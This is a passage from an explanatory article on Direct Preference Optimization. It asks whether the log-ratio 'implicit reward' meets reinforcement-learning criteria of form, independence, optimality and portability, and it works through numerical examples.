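# Is the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy a reward in the reinforcement-learning sense?

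## What do reinforcement learning and DPO each mean by "reward"?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer a judge preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) offered it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a longer procedure in which developers first train a separate network to score answers and then train the language model to obtain high scores. DPO needs no scoring network. The paper is nevertheless subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", because a short formula turns the finished model's probabilities into a score for any answer, and the paper calls that score a reward.

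"Reward" has an older and stricter meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that RLHF is named after. There, the reward is part of a problem that someone defines before any system begins to solve it. Whether DPO's score is a reward in this sense matters in practice, because a researcher who treats it as one may use it to rank new answers, train a second model, or infer the goal the first model learned in training.

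DPO is widely used. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert traces its popularity to the model Zephyr-β in October 2023 and lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B among the later models that used DPO or a variant. In *Lecture 6* of the accompanying course, he says that Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still had a DPO stage in 2025, though he regards DPO as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

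### Reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes a series of choices in an environment. At each step the agent is in a state s, which describes everything relevant to what happens next, and takes an action a. The environment then produces a single number, the reward, and moves to a new state s′ with a probability given by the transition function P(s′|s,a). States, actions, transitions and rewards make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning task.

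A maze is a simple case. The state is the square on which the agent stands, the actions are the four directions, and a common choice of reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the exit. The reward function here is R(s,a) = −1. Some texts write R(s,a,s′) instead, which lets the number depend on where the action led: on a slippery floor, a step might cost 10 only if it ends in a ditch. Averaging over the possible next states takes one from the longer form to the shorter:

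R(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · R(s,a,s′)

Neither form has a place for the agent's way of choosing. That is the job of the policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. When an agent follows a policy from a starting state to the end of the task, the result is an episode, and the sum of the rewards along the way is the return:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

An episode of twelve steps in the maze has a return of −12. For tasks without a natural end, the usual definition multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below one so that the sum stays finite. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. In the maze, that means taking the shortest way out.

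Reward is easy to confuse with value, which is the return an agent can expect from a state onwards under some policy. Two steps in the maze can have the same reward of −1 even though one leads towards the exit and the other into a dead end. Only the values of the squares they lead to reflect this difference. Computing a value requires both the rewards and a policy, but the rewards can be defined without a value or a policy.

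Reinforcement learning treats this order of dependence as a principle. Practitioners consider the computation of reward external to the agent, even when both run on the same machine, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could rewrite it would no longer face that task. The agent may know the reward formula but cannot change it. The reward also specifies what the designer wants and leaves open how to achieve it. For example, a chess program receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. If its designer also rewarded it for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

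Inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starts from optimal behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. The paper first characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, since behaviour alone does not single out one reward. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Even so, the working assumption is that a reward came first and the behaviour followed from it.

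### Preference training with an explicit reward model

Nobody can write down R for "a helpful answer" the way one can for a maze, so RLHF estimates it from human comparisons. Developers start with a language model fine-tuned on good example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). For each prompt x, they sample two whole answers, called completions, and ask people which is better. The simplest way to fit this into reinforcement learning is to treat the prompt as the state and the whole completion y as a single action, after which the episode ends. This one-step problem is called a contextual bandit.

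To get from choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how the numbers produce the choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each completion has a hidden reward r(x,y) and that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. With equal rewards, people choose each answer half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better answer about 73% of the choices, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference counts: adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing.

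Developers then train a network r_φ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If y_w is the preferred completion in a pair and y_l the rejected one, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l))

The network usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a linear layer added on top that outputs a single number. Since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, some developers shift the scores so that they average zero over the dataset. The result is an explicit reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a completion and returns a score.

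In the last stage the language model itself trains against that score, under a restraint. The KL-regularised objective is

maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here the expectation is over prompts from the dataset and completions from π. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over completions drawn from π; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The parameter β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. With no penalty, the optimal policy would give all its probability to whichever completion scored highest.

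Because a language model generates text by picking discrete tokens, one cannot simply differentiate this objective through the generated text. Developers commonly turn to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and feed it the combined quantity

r_φ(x,y) − β [log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

where θ stands for the parameters of the policy in training. So RLHF practice already uses the word "reward" loosely. The number that PPO receives under that name contains a term that changes whenever the policy changes. That term enters with a minus sign, as a charge for leaving the reference policy. In DPO the same expression returns with a plus sign.

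### How DPO does without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective and solve it with algebra. Writing the KL divergence as an expectation turns the objective into

maximise over π: E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by −β makes this a minimisation:

minimise over π: E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm, that of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). This would be a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator if that expression were a probability distribution. It is not, because its values do not add up to one over all completions. The remedy is to divide it by its own sum, the partition function:

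Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

After this correction the objective reads

minimise over π: E_x[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)·exp(r(x,·)/β)/Z(x)) − log Z(x)]

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on π, so no choice of π can affect the last term. What remains is a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The optimal policy for the reward r is therefore

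π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each completion's probability raised or lowered according to its reward. The proof assumes π can be any distribution, but a real network can only approximate the solution.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible completions, A and B. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, the rewards are 2 and 0, and β is 1. The weights are 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 for A and 0.8 for B, so Z ≈ 2.28, and the optimal policy chooses A about 65% of the time. If β were 4, it would choose A 29% of the time, closer to the reference policy's 20%, and if β were 0.5, it would choose A 93% of the time.

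For real language models this solution is hard to use directly. Z(x) is a sum over every possible completion, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ completions of a hundred tokens. But one can turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example, log(0.65/0.2) ≈ 1.18, log(0.35/0.8) ≈ −0.82, and log Z ≈ 0.82. Adding log Z to each of the other two values recovers the original rewards, 2 and 0. The equation also shows that once the policy is optimal, the reward minus PPO's penalty equals β log Z(x) for every completion to a prompt, so moving probability from one completion to another gains nothing.

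Here the Bradley–Terry model does the decisive work. It uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for both completions because they answer the same prompt. When one substitutes the formula for r into the preference probability, the term that nobody can compute drops out:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

In the example this is σ(1.18 + 0.82) = σ(2), or 88%, exactly what the original rewards predict. It remains to put the trainable policy π_θ where the unknown optimal policy stood, and to fit it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. For one pair, the DPO loss is

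−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

This loss has the same form as the loss for an explicit reward model, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the network's score. Much of the later dispute depends on this substitution. The inversion began with a reward r and its optimal policy, but the loss contains no r. It takes a policy and treats the log-ratio as the reward for which that policy would be optimal. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as fitting a reward whose optimal policy is simply π_θ.

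For each pair, the gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of the preferred completion up and that of the rejected completion down. Both pushes have a weight of σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)), where r̂ is the log-ratio multiplied by β. The weight is close to 1 when r̂ ranks the pair the wrong way round by a wide margin, and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. At the start of training, the policy and the reference are normally the same model, so r̂ is zero for every completion and every pair has a weight of one half. The weighting seems to matter, because a version without it could make the language model degenerate. The preferred completion can still become less probable during training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both completions lose probability, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger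 factor. Lambert notes that the preferred completion's log-probability can drift down in real training runs.

### Which quantity carries the name

Two expressions compete for the title of DPO's reward. One is the full right-hand side of the inverted formula, including β log Z(x). The other is the log-ratio alone. Rafailov and colleagues write

r̂_θ(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

and call this "the reward implicitly defined by" the language model and the reference model. Their published code does the same. It returns a variable named "rewards", which holds β times the difference of the two log-probabilities, and it cuts this variable off from the gradient. The loss comes from a separate line and does not use it. In the code, then, the reward is a by-product that one can read out during training, although the loss contains the same log-ratios.

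Other writers are less consistent. Lambert uses "implicit reward" for the full formula with β log Z(x) in his lecture, but for the log-ratio in his chapter. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe the full formula as the reward recovered from the optimal policy. Including β log Z(x) doesn't affect how two answers to the same prompt compare, since the term is the same for both, but it can change how answers to different prompts compare. From here on, "implied reward" means the log-ratio without the partition function, as in the original paper. Most of the literature calls this the "implicit reward."

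Computing the implied reward takes only one pass through each of the two models. A language model's probability for a completion is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, as Liu and colleagues set out, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens. Implied rewards tend to look small because β is small; the default in the original paper is 0.1. If training has made an answer 148 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the log-ratio is 5 and, at that default, the implied reward is 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that people will prefer this answer 62% of the time over one whose probability has not changed.

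The original experiments support DPO as a way to train policies. In one, the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Over 22 training runs with various settings, DPO reached a higher classifier score than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the classifier. In another, GPT-4 compared machine summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Both experiments measured the quality of the text that the policies produced, which doesn't establish how well the implied reward scores text.

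### Four tests for a reward

The definitions above give four conditions, all of which the reward in a maze meets. The conditions are worth keeping separate because a quantity can meet one and fail another.

To pass the test of *form*, a reward must assign a number to every pair of state and action. In the maze, each pair of square and direction has one. For a language model, someone must first choose what counts as a state and an action. The state could be a prompt and the action a whole answer, or the state could be the text so far and the action the next token. The formula must then return a finite number for every pair, including those with strings that neither model is likely to generate.

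*Independence* requires that the reward's value not depend on the policy being trained. The −1 per step meets this condition because it is set before any agent enters the maze. An explicit reward model meets it in a weaker sense. The model is itself trained, on the choices of a particular group of people, but developers can finish it before the policy starts to learn from it, and the score of a given answer then stays the same while the policy changes. PPO's penalty term does not meet the condition at all. The implied reward depends on two models, the policy and the reference, so the condition must be checked for each, and the result may differ between them.

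The values of a reward must also add up to a return, and the policy that supposedly pursues the reward must be optimal for that return. Action-values, the expected returns after each action, have the right form because there is one for every state and action, but they fail this requirement because adding them up over an episode counts later rewards repeatedly. (The advantage, a related quantity, is the action-value minus the value of the state.) "Optimal" also has to be defined relative to an objective. In the example with two completions, a policy that maximised reward alone would always choose A, while the optimal policy under the KL penalty at β = 1 chooses it 65% of the time. Optimality also means little by itself, because a reward of zero makes every policy optimal for the plain return.

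The last test is *portability*, which means that a reward can train a different policy from the one it came from, or be used in an environment that has changed. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning value this property of rewards most. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ...". In its self-driving car example, an algorithm estimates from records of human driving how much weight drivers give to different features of a situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a policy for the resulting reward without any further knowledge of how the humans drove. Similarly, if a robot's wheels begin to slip, its old sequence of moves may take it into a wall, but a reward of −1 per step still describes the task and can be used to train a new policy.

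## Is a score for a whole completion a function of a state and an action?

The implied reward is a number for a prompt and a finished answer, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time. If each token is an action, the implied reward of a 200-token answer is a single score for 200 actions. That looks more like a return than a reward, so the implied reward would fail the test of form. Whether this objection holds depends on what counts as an action.

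### The completion as one action

In the contextual bandit, the whole completion is a single action, so a function of prompt and completion is a function of state and action. Each episode has only one reward, so the reward equals the return. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO entirely in this setting and write r(x,y) for both explicit and implied rewards. The implied reward is also finite for every prompt and completion. A language model computes probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so any finite string has a finite log-probability under both the trained policy and the reference model. The formula would fail to give a finite number only if someone blocked certain tokens outright, for instance by setting their reference probability to zero.

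*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating RLHF as a bandit problem, with the full answer as the action, is more appropriate than treating each token as an action, because RLHF rewards only the full answer and has no true rewards for the tokens in between. The paper compares PPO, which treats each token as an action, with RLOO, which samples several completions for a prompt, compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others, and adjusts the probability of each completion as a whole. RLOO did better than PPO on all the models and datasets tested. Training can therefore do without the token-level view, but this doesn't make that view wrong. PPO relies on it, and the implied reward should have the right form there too.

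### The token as the action

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out the token-level MDP. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. An episode starts with a prompt and ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token. The transitions are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text.

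Any score r(x,y) for finished completions fits into this process as a reward on the last token:

R(s,a) = r(x,y) if a ends the completion, where y is the text in s after the prompt, followed by a

R(s,a) = 0 otherwise

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current step, meaning the state, the action and perhaps the next state, and not on how the agent got there. In chess, a reward for a draw by repetition isn't Markov if the state is only the current board, because the draw depends on earlier positions. It becomes Markov if the state also includes the list of moves. A language model's state is like that list because it contains every earlier token. When the model is about to produce its last token, the state and that token together determine the completion and therefore any score for it. Any such score is Markov, whether it is a count of the commas in the answer or the implied reward.

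Many reinforcement-learning tasks have a reward of zero until the end, such as chess with a reward of +1 for a win. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, call the language-model version "outcome-only" reinforcement learning. The construction also works when text has a maximum length. The last token may then be an ordinary word, but the state determines how long the text already is, so the reward still depends only on state and action.

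The two readings also set the same task. For a given prompt, a policy's expected return in the token-level MDP is

Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x,y)

and this is also its expected reward in the bandit. The KL penalty carries over as well, because the log-ratio for a completion is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. A policy that is optimal under one reading is therefore optimal under the other.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, see this agreement as a defect. They examine the MDP used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, in which an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each state already contains all the earlier actions, and the reward arrives only at the end. They argue that this makes the MDP degenerate, because generating tokens is just a way of assembling one large action, and the problem is really a contextual bandit.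 Their criticism is about how much sequential structure the task offers a learning algorithm. It doesn't affect the form of the reward, since a contextual bandit also has a reward function.

### The per-token reward in PPO

The same objection applies to explicit reward models, because they also score whole completions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts, notes that its reward model scores only entire summaries, although PPO treats every token as a time step. The network can output a number at every token, but *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a case study of the same task, counts only the output at the end-of-sequence token as valid and reports that the others are almost always negative. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), warns that the reward model's scores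 become unpredictable if a length limit regularly cuts answers off, so it recommends scoring only at the end-of-sequence token and penalizing answers that run too long.

PPO still needs a reward for every token. According to Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, the one it receives in practice is

r(s_t,a_t) = β log π_ref(a_t|s_t) if the completion continues after a_t

r(s_t,a_t) = r(x,y) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t) if a_t ends the completion

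The usual KL penalty also contains the term −β log π_θ(a_t|s_t). Here that term is a separate part of the objective, a bonus for entropy, which is the average of −log π_θ over the policy's own choices. Other descriptions keep the whole penalty in the reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) subtracts β(log π_θ − log π_ref) at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the usual arrangement. Both arrangements give the same expected total.

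For example, suppose a completion consists of one word and the end-of-sequence token, and the reward model gives it a score of 1.5. The policy gives the word a probability of 0.6 and the reference policy gives it 0.3, while both give the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.9. With β = 0.05, the main setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the word receives a reward of −0.05 × log 2 ≈ −0.035. The end-of-sequence token receives the reward model's entire score of 1.5, although it adds nothing to the answer's content.

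Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call it an "interesting contradiction" that developers train the reward model as if for a bandit, while PPO estimates values and updates the policy token by token. The construction above shows that this mismatch doesn't make the reward ill-formed. Anyone who rejects the implied reward because it scores whole completions must also reject the reward models in ordinary RLHF.

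### When the state leaves something out

All of this relies on the state containing everything that the score depends on. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study what happens when it doesn't. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. They prove that for some tasks no such reward exists. In one counterexample, Bob passes through two states, s₀ and s₁, with the same two actions in each, and Alice wants him to use each action once. To rank a₁ then a₂ above a₁ then a₁, the reward must satisfy

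R(s₀,a₁) + R(s₁,a₂) > R(s₀,a₁) + R(s₁,a₁), so R(s₁,a₂) > R(s₁,a₁)

To rank a₂ then a₁ above a₂ then a₂, the reward must satisfy R(s₁,a₁) > R(s₁,a₂). No reward can meet both requirements, because s₁ is the same state whichever action came first. Such failures seem to be common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of these sets.

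This counterexample doesn't arise in the token-level MDP. The second state is the prompt plus a₁ in one case and the prompt plus a₂ in the other, so the reward can favour a different next token in each. Abel and colleagues leave aside rewards that depend on history, partly because including them might require a different state space, but a language model's state space already consists of histories. The drawback, which they also point out, is that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with length, so a learner rarely sees the same one twice and has to generalise.

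Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead. Suppose someone ranks histories, and gambles between histories, consistently enough to satisfy the standard axioms of expected-utility theory. Then every history has a utility u, and the reward for a new step can be the change in utility that it brings:

r(step; history) = u(history + step) − u(history)

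This reward always exists, but computing it may require the entire history. For it to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a further axiom. Without discounting, the axiom says that if two histories are equally likely, the person doesn't care which one has a given step added at its beginning. If a step were just a token, each token would add a fixed amount to a text's score, so "not" would add the same amount in every sentence. In the token-level MDP, however, each step includes all the text before the token, so the change in utility is a function of state and action.

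The objection does apply when the annotator's judgement depends on text that is no longer in the state. Suppose a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and the software removes the opening. An annotator who has read the whole conversation may reject an answer because it repeats advice from the opening. The same answer may be fine in a conversation with a different opening but the same remaining text. A function of the remaining text and the answer must give both cases the same score. The two-action counterexample also applies when a task spans separate conversations. Someone who asks for a gift idea in two conversations may want two different ideas, but the second conversation doesn't contain the first answer.

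The annotator may also know something that was never in the text. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent and sends it rewards based on those observations. The implied reward cannot depend on such information, because its only inputs are the prompt and the completion. Suppose people ask what to wear, and annotators can see the weather although no prompt mentions it. On the Bradley–Terry scale, "a coat" scores 4 higher than "a T-shirt" on cold days and 1 lower on warm days. If half the days are cold, the average difference is 1.5. But annotators choose the coat 98% of the time on cold days and 27% on warm days, or about 63% overall, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.5. A reward fitted to these choices is a function of the prompt and the completion, but it matches neither the judgements on any given day nor their average.

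The text usually doesn't identify the annotator either. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement may be the random variation that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But if the researchers had different standards, no single function of the text could match them all.

Some goals cannot be expressed as a score for completions, even when the text contains everything relevant. A developer might want the most helpful answers possible as long as the average rate of rude ones stays below a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals like this can violate the axioms of expected-utility theory. When they do, even a reward that depends on the full history cannot express them. Explicit reward models have this limitation as much as the implied reward does.

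### One total, many parts

Putting the whole score on the last token is only one way to turn it into per-token rewards. For example, the two-token completions "Yes." and "Yes!" might have scores of 2 and 1. Each row below is a possible reward function for these tokens.

| Reward for "Yes" | Reward for "." after "Yes" | Reward for "!" after "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | −4 |

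Every row gives the same totals, as would any row that assigns a number c to "Yes", 2 − c to "." and 1 − c to "!". The token-level Bradley–Terry model uses only the sum of the rewards over a completion, so each row predicts that people will choose "Yes." over "Yes!" about 73% of the time. More comparisons of whole answers would not show which row is right. For a completion of a hundred tokens, 99 of the rewards can be chosen freely even when the total is fixed.

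But not every division of a total is a reward function. An even split would give "Yes" a reward of 1 when a full stop follows and 0.5 when an exclamation mark follows, although the state and the action are the same. Samineni and colleagues describe an even split in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that trained DeepSeek-R1. Once a completion is finished, GRPO calculates a training signal and gives the same signal to every token. This assigns credit to the tokens but doesn't define a reward R(s,a) for each one.

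The rows of the table differ by potential-based shaping, which adds Φ(next state) − Φ(state) to each reward for some function Φ. These additions cancel along a completion except at the two ends, so the total stays the same if Φ is zero for the bare prompt and for every finished text. In the table, Φ is 0, 1 or 5 after "Yes". The converse also holds, because each text can be reached in only one way. If two per-token rewards have the same total for every completion, they differ by the shaping in which Φ(s) is the difference between their running totals at text s. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues count such rewards as equivalent, relying on a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that they have the same optimal policy. The implied reward is a sum of token log-ratios, so it comes with one particular division among tokens, but any other division with the same totals would fit the preference data equally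 well.

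## What does dependence on the reference policy do to the reward?

Comparisons of whole answers also don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, since only the differences between scores affect the choices. DPO uses the reference policy to set this level, so what an implied reward of, say, 0.5 means depends on the reference.

### Rewards that differ only by prompt

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

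r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = f(x)

The difference may be 100 for one prompt and −3 for another, but it must be the same for every answer to a given prompt. This definition sorts all reward functions into equivalence classes, and the paper proves two lemmas about the members of a class.

Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences (Lemma 1). In the Bradley–Terry model f(x) cancels, as β log Z(x) did in the derivation of DPO. It also cancels in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings of several answers. Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective (Lemma 2). Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every answer's weight, π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), and the sum of those weights, Z(x), by exp(f(x)/β), so the probabilities don't change. Preference data therefore cannot identify the true reward within a class, but a developer who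 only wants the optimal policy doesn't need to know it.

Theorem 1 states that every class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If r is any reward in the class and π is its optimal policy, the inverted formula shows that subtracting β log Z(x) from r gives this expression. The result stays in the class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The proof assumes that β is positive and that the reference policy gives every answer a probability above zero.

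Each class has only one such member. Suppose that two policies, π and π′, produced log-ratios that differ by f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x)·exp(f(x)/β) for every answer. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so exp(f(x)/β) must equal 1 and f(x) must be zero. The member that DPO selects is the one that satisfies

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1

For a log-ratio, each term of this sum is simply π(y|x), so the condition amounts to the rule that probabilities add up to one.

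In principle, then, DPO's log-ratios can express any preferences that an explicit reward model can express through Bradley–Terry. DPO's condition is a convention, like shifting an explicit reward model's scores to average zero, but it depends on the reference policy and on β.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and β is 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
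| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight, π_ref · exp(r) | 0.5 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| Optimal policy | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Implied reward | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |

The weights add up to Z = 2.793, so each implied reward differs from the original by log Z ≈ 1.03. C is still 1 ahead of B, and B is still 1 ahead of A, but the zero point moves from A's score to the score of any answer that has the same probability under the policy and the reference. B's implied reward is close to zero because its probability only falls from 0.3 to 0.292.

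A negative implied reward is therefore not a sign of a bad answer. If a developer instead shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero over the reference policy's answers, the three scores would be −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, and B's score would be positive.

The shifted zero point matters most in comparisons between prompts. Suppose every answer to a second prompt has a reward of 2. No answer is better than another, so the optimal policy equals the reference and all the implied rewards are zero. Answer C to the first prompt also has an original reward of 2, but its implied reward is 0.97. A filter that keeps answers with an implied reward above 0.5 would keep C and discard every answer to the second prompt. In the maze, by contrast, a reward of −1 means the same on every square.

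### Changing the reference afterwards

If we score the same policy, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), against a different reference that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the log-ratios become −0.11, 0.38 and −0.13. C goes from the best answer to the worst, although the policy hasn't changed.

In general, replacing π_ref with π_ref′ changes the implied reward by

β log(π_ref(y|x)/π_ref′(y|x))

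In the example, this adds 0.92 to A's reward and 0.41 to B's, and subtracts 1.10 from C's. Because the change differs from answer to answer, the old and new rewards belong to different classes and predict different preferences. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose C over A 88% of the time with the original reference and slightly less than half the time with the new one.

Both calculations are correct because the policy is optimal for each reward relative to the reference used to calculate it. If the reference gives C a probability of 20%, raising it to 53% is optimal only if C's reward is high, whereas a drop from 60% to 53% implies that C's reward is low.

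If the reference policy stays the same during and after training, it and the trained policy together define an ordinary function that assigns a fixed number to each pair of prompt and completion. The reference is as much a part of this function as the weights are of an explicit reward model. Substituting another reference after training gives a different function, and nothing ensures that it fits the preferences DPO was trained on. Determining the implied reward of a published DPO model therefore requires the reference policy and the value of β used in training, as well as the model itself.

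However, the reference need not be the model that wrote the answers. When the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the preferred answers and use that as the reference. In their Reddit experiment, the annotated summaries came from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model. In both cases, the implied reward is well defined as long as it is computed with the reference used in the loss.

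Repeated training can cause confusion on this point. Suppose a developer runs DPO once, producing π₁, and then runs it again with π₁ as the new reference, producing π₂. At the start of the second round the implied reward is zero for every answer, whatever the first round achieved. The two rounds add up:

log(π₂/π_ref) = log(π₂/π₁) + log(π₁/π_ref)

If an answer's probability rose tenfold in the first round and did not change in the second, its implied reward computed from the second round alone is zero.

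The implied reward can depend on a fixed reference and still meet the independence condition, but its dependence on the policy violates that condition because the reward changes with every policy update. Unlike RLHF, DPO has no stage in which a finished reward is used to train the policy.

### Does training respect the reference?

The derivation of DPO assumes that the trained policy balances preferences against distance from the reference. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that this can fail with common kinds of data. Many datasets contain two answers for each prompt and a single label, so the recorded preference for one of them is 100%. The DPO loss for such a pair falls towards zero as the gap between the log-ratios grows without limit. Since the preferred answer's probability cannot exceed one, this requires the rejected answer's probability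 to approach zero, whatever the reference policy and however large the positive β.

Real training doesn't reach this end point because it usually starts from the reference, takes small steps and stops early, so the policy still resembles the reference. But Hu and colleagues prove that under constraints such as early stopping or weight decay, which DPO's derivation leaves out, DPO and RLHF can produce different policies, even if RLHF uses the true reward. In a simulation with three possible answers, they applied the same weight-decay penalty to both methods. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and grew further apart as it increased.

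One can still compute the log-ratio for a policy from constrained training, and it still satisfies DPO's condition on the sum. But it is doubtful whether the log-ratio still equals the true reward up to a function of the prompt, as it does in the worked example.

### The same log-ratio as a penalty

The worked example also shows how this log-ratio acts as the penalty in PPO. At the start the penalty is zero, and PPO receives rewards of 0, 1 and 2. As the policy moves probability towards C, the penalty on C grows, while A and B can end up with a negative penalty, which is a bonus. At the optimum PPO receives

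A: 0 − (−1.03) = 1.03

B: 1 − (−0.03) = 1.03

C: 2 − 0.97 = 1.03

At the optimum, reward minus penalty equals β log Z(x) for every answer, so the differences in penalty equal the differences in reward. This is why β times the log-ratio can be a penalty in PPO and a reward in DPO. The equality doesn't hold before the optimum. At the start of PPO training, the log-ratio is zero for all three answers, even though their rewards differ.

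The value 1.03 is also the highest score any policy can achieve on the KL-regularised objective for this prompt. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a KL divergence from the reference of 0.32, so its score is 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03. An answer's implied reward is therefore its original reward minus this highest score.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that subtracting this amount can make training more stable, though it doesn't change the optimal policy. Without the subtraction, if all answers to a prompt score around 50, each sampled answer produces a large update that makes that answer more likely, and these updates cancel only over many samples. PPO users can train another network to estimate this amount for each prompt, but that network can be hard to train. Some earlier projects instead subtracted the score of a human-written answer. The implied reward needs no such correction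 because this amount has already been subtracted from it.

Other penalties can be harder to combine with a reward. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replaced the KL divergence in PPO with alternatives and found that some made training unstable when included in the reward. These penalties varied over a much wider range, which made it difficult to learn accurate value estimates. Moving the penalty from the reward to a separate loss improved the results.

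### Why logged rewards fall

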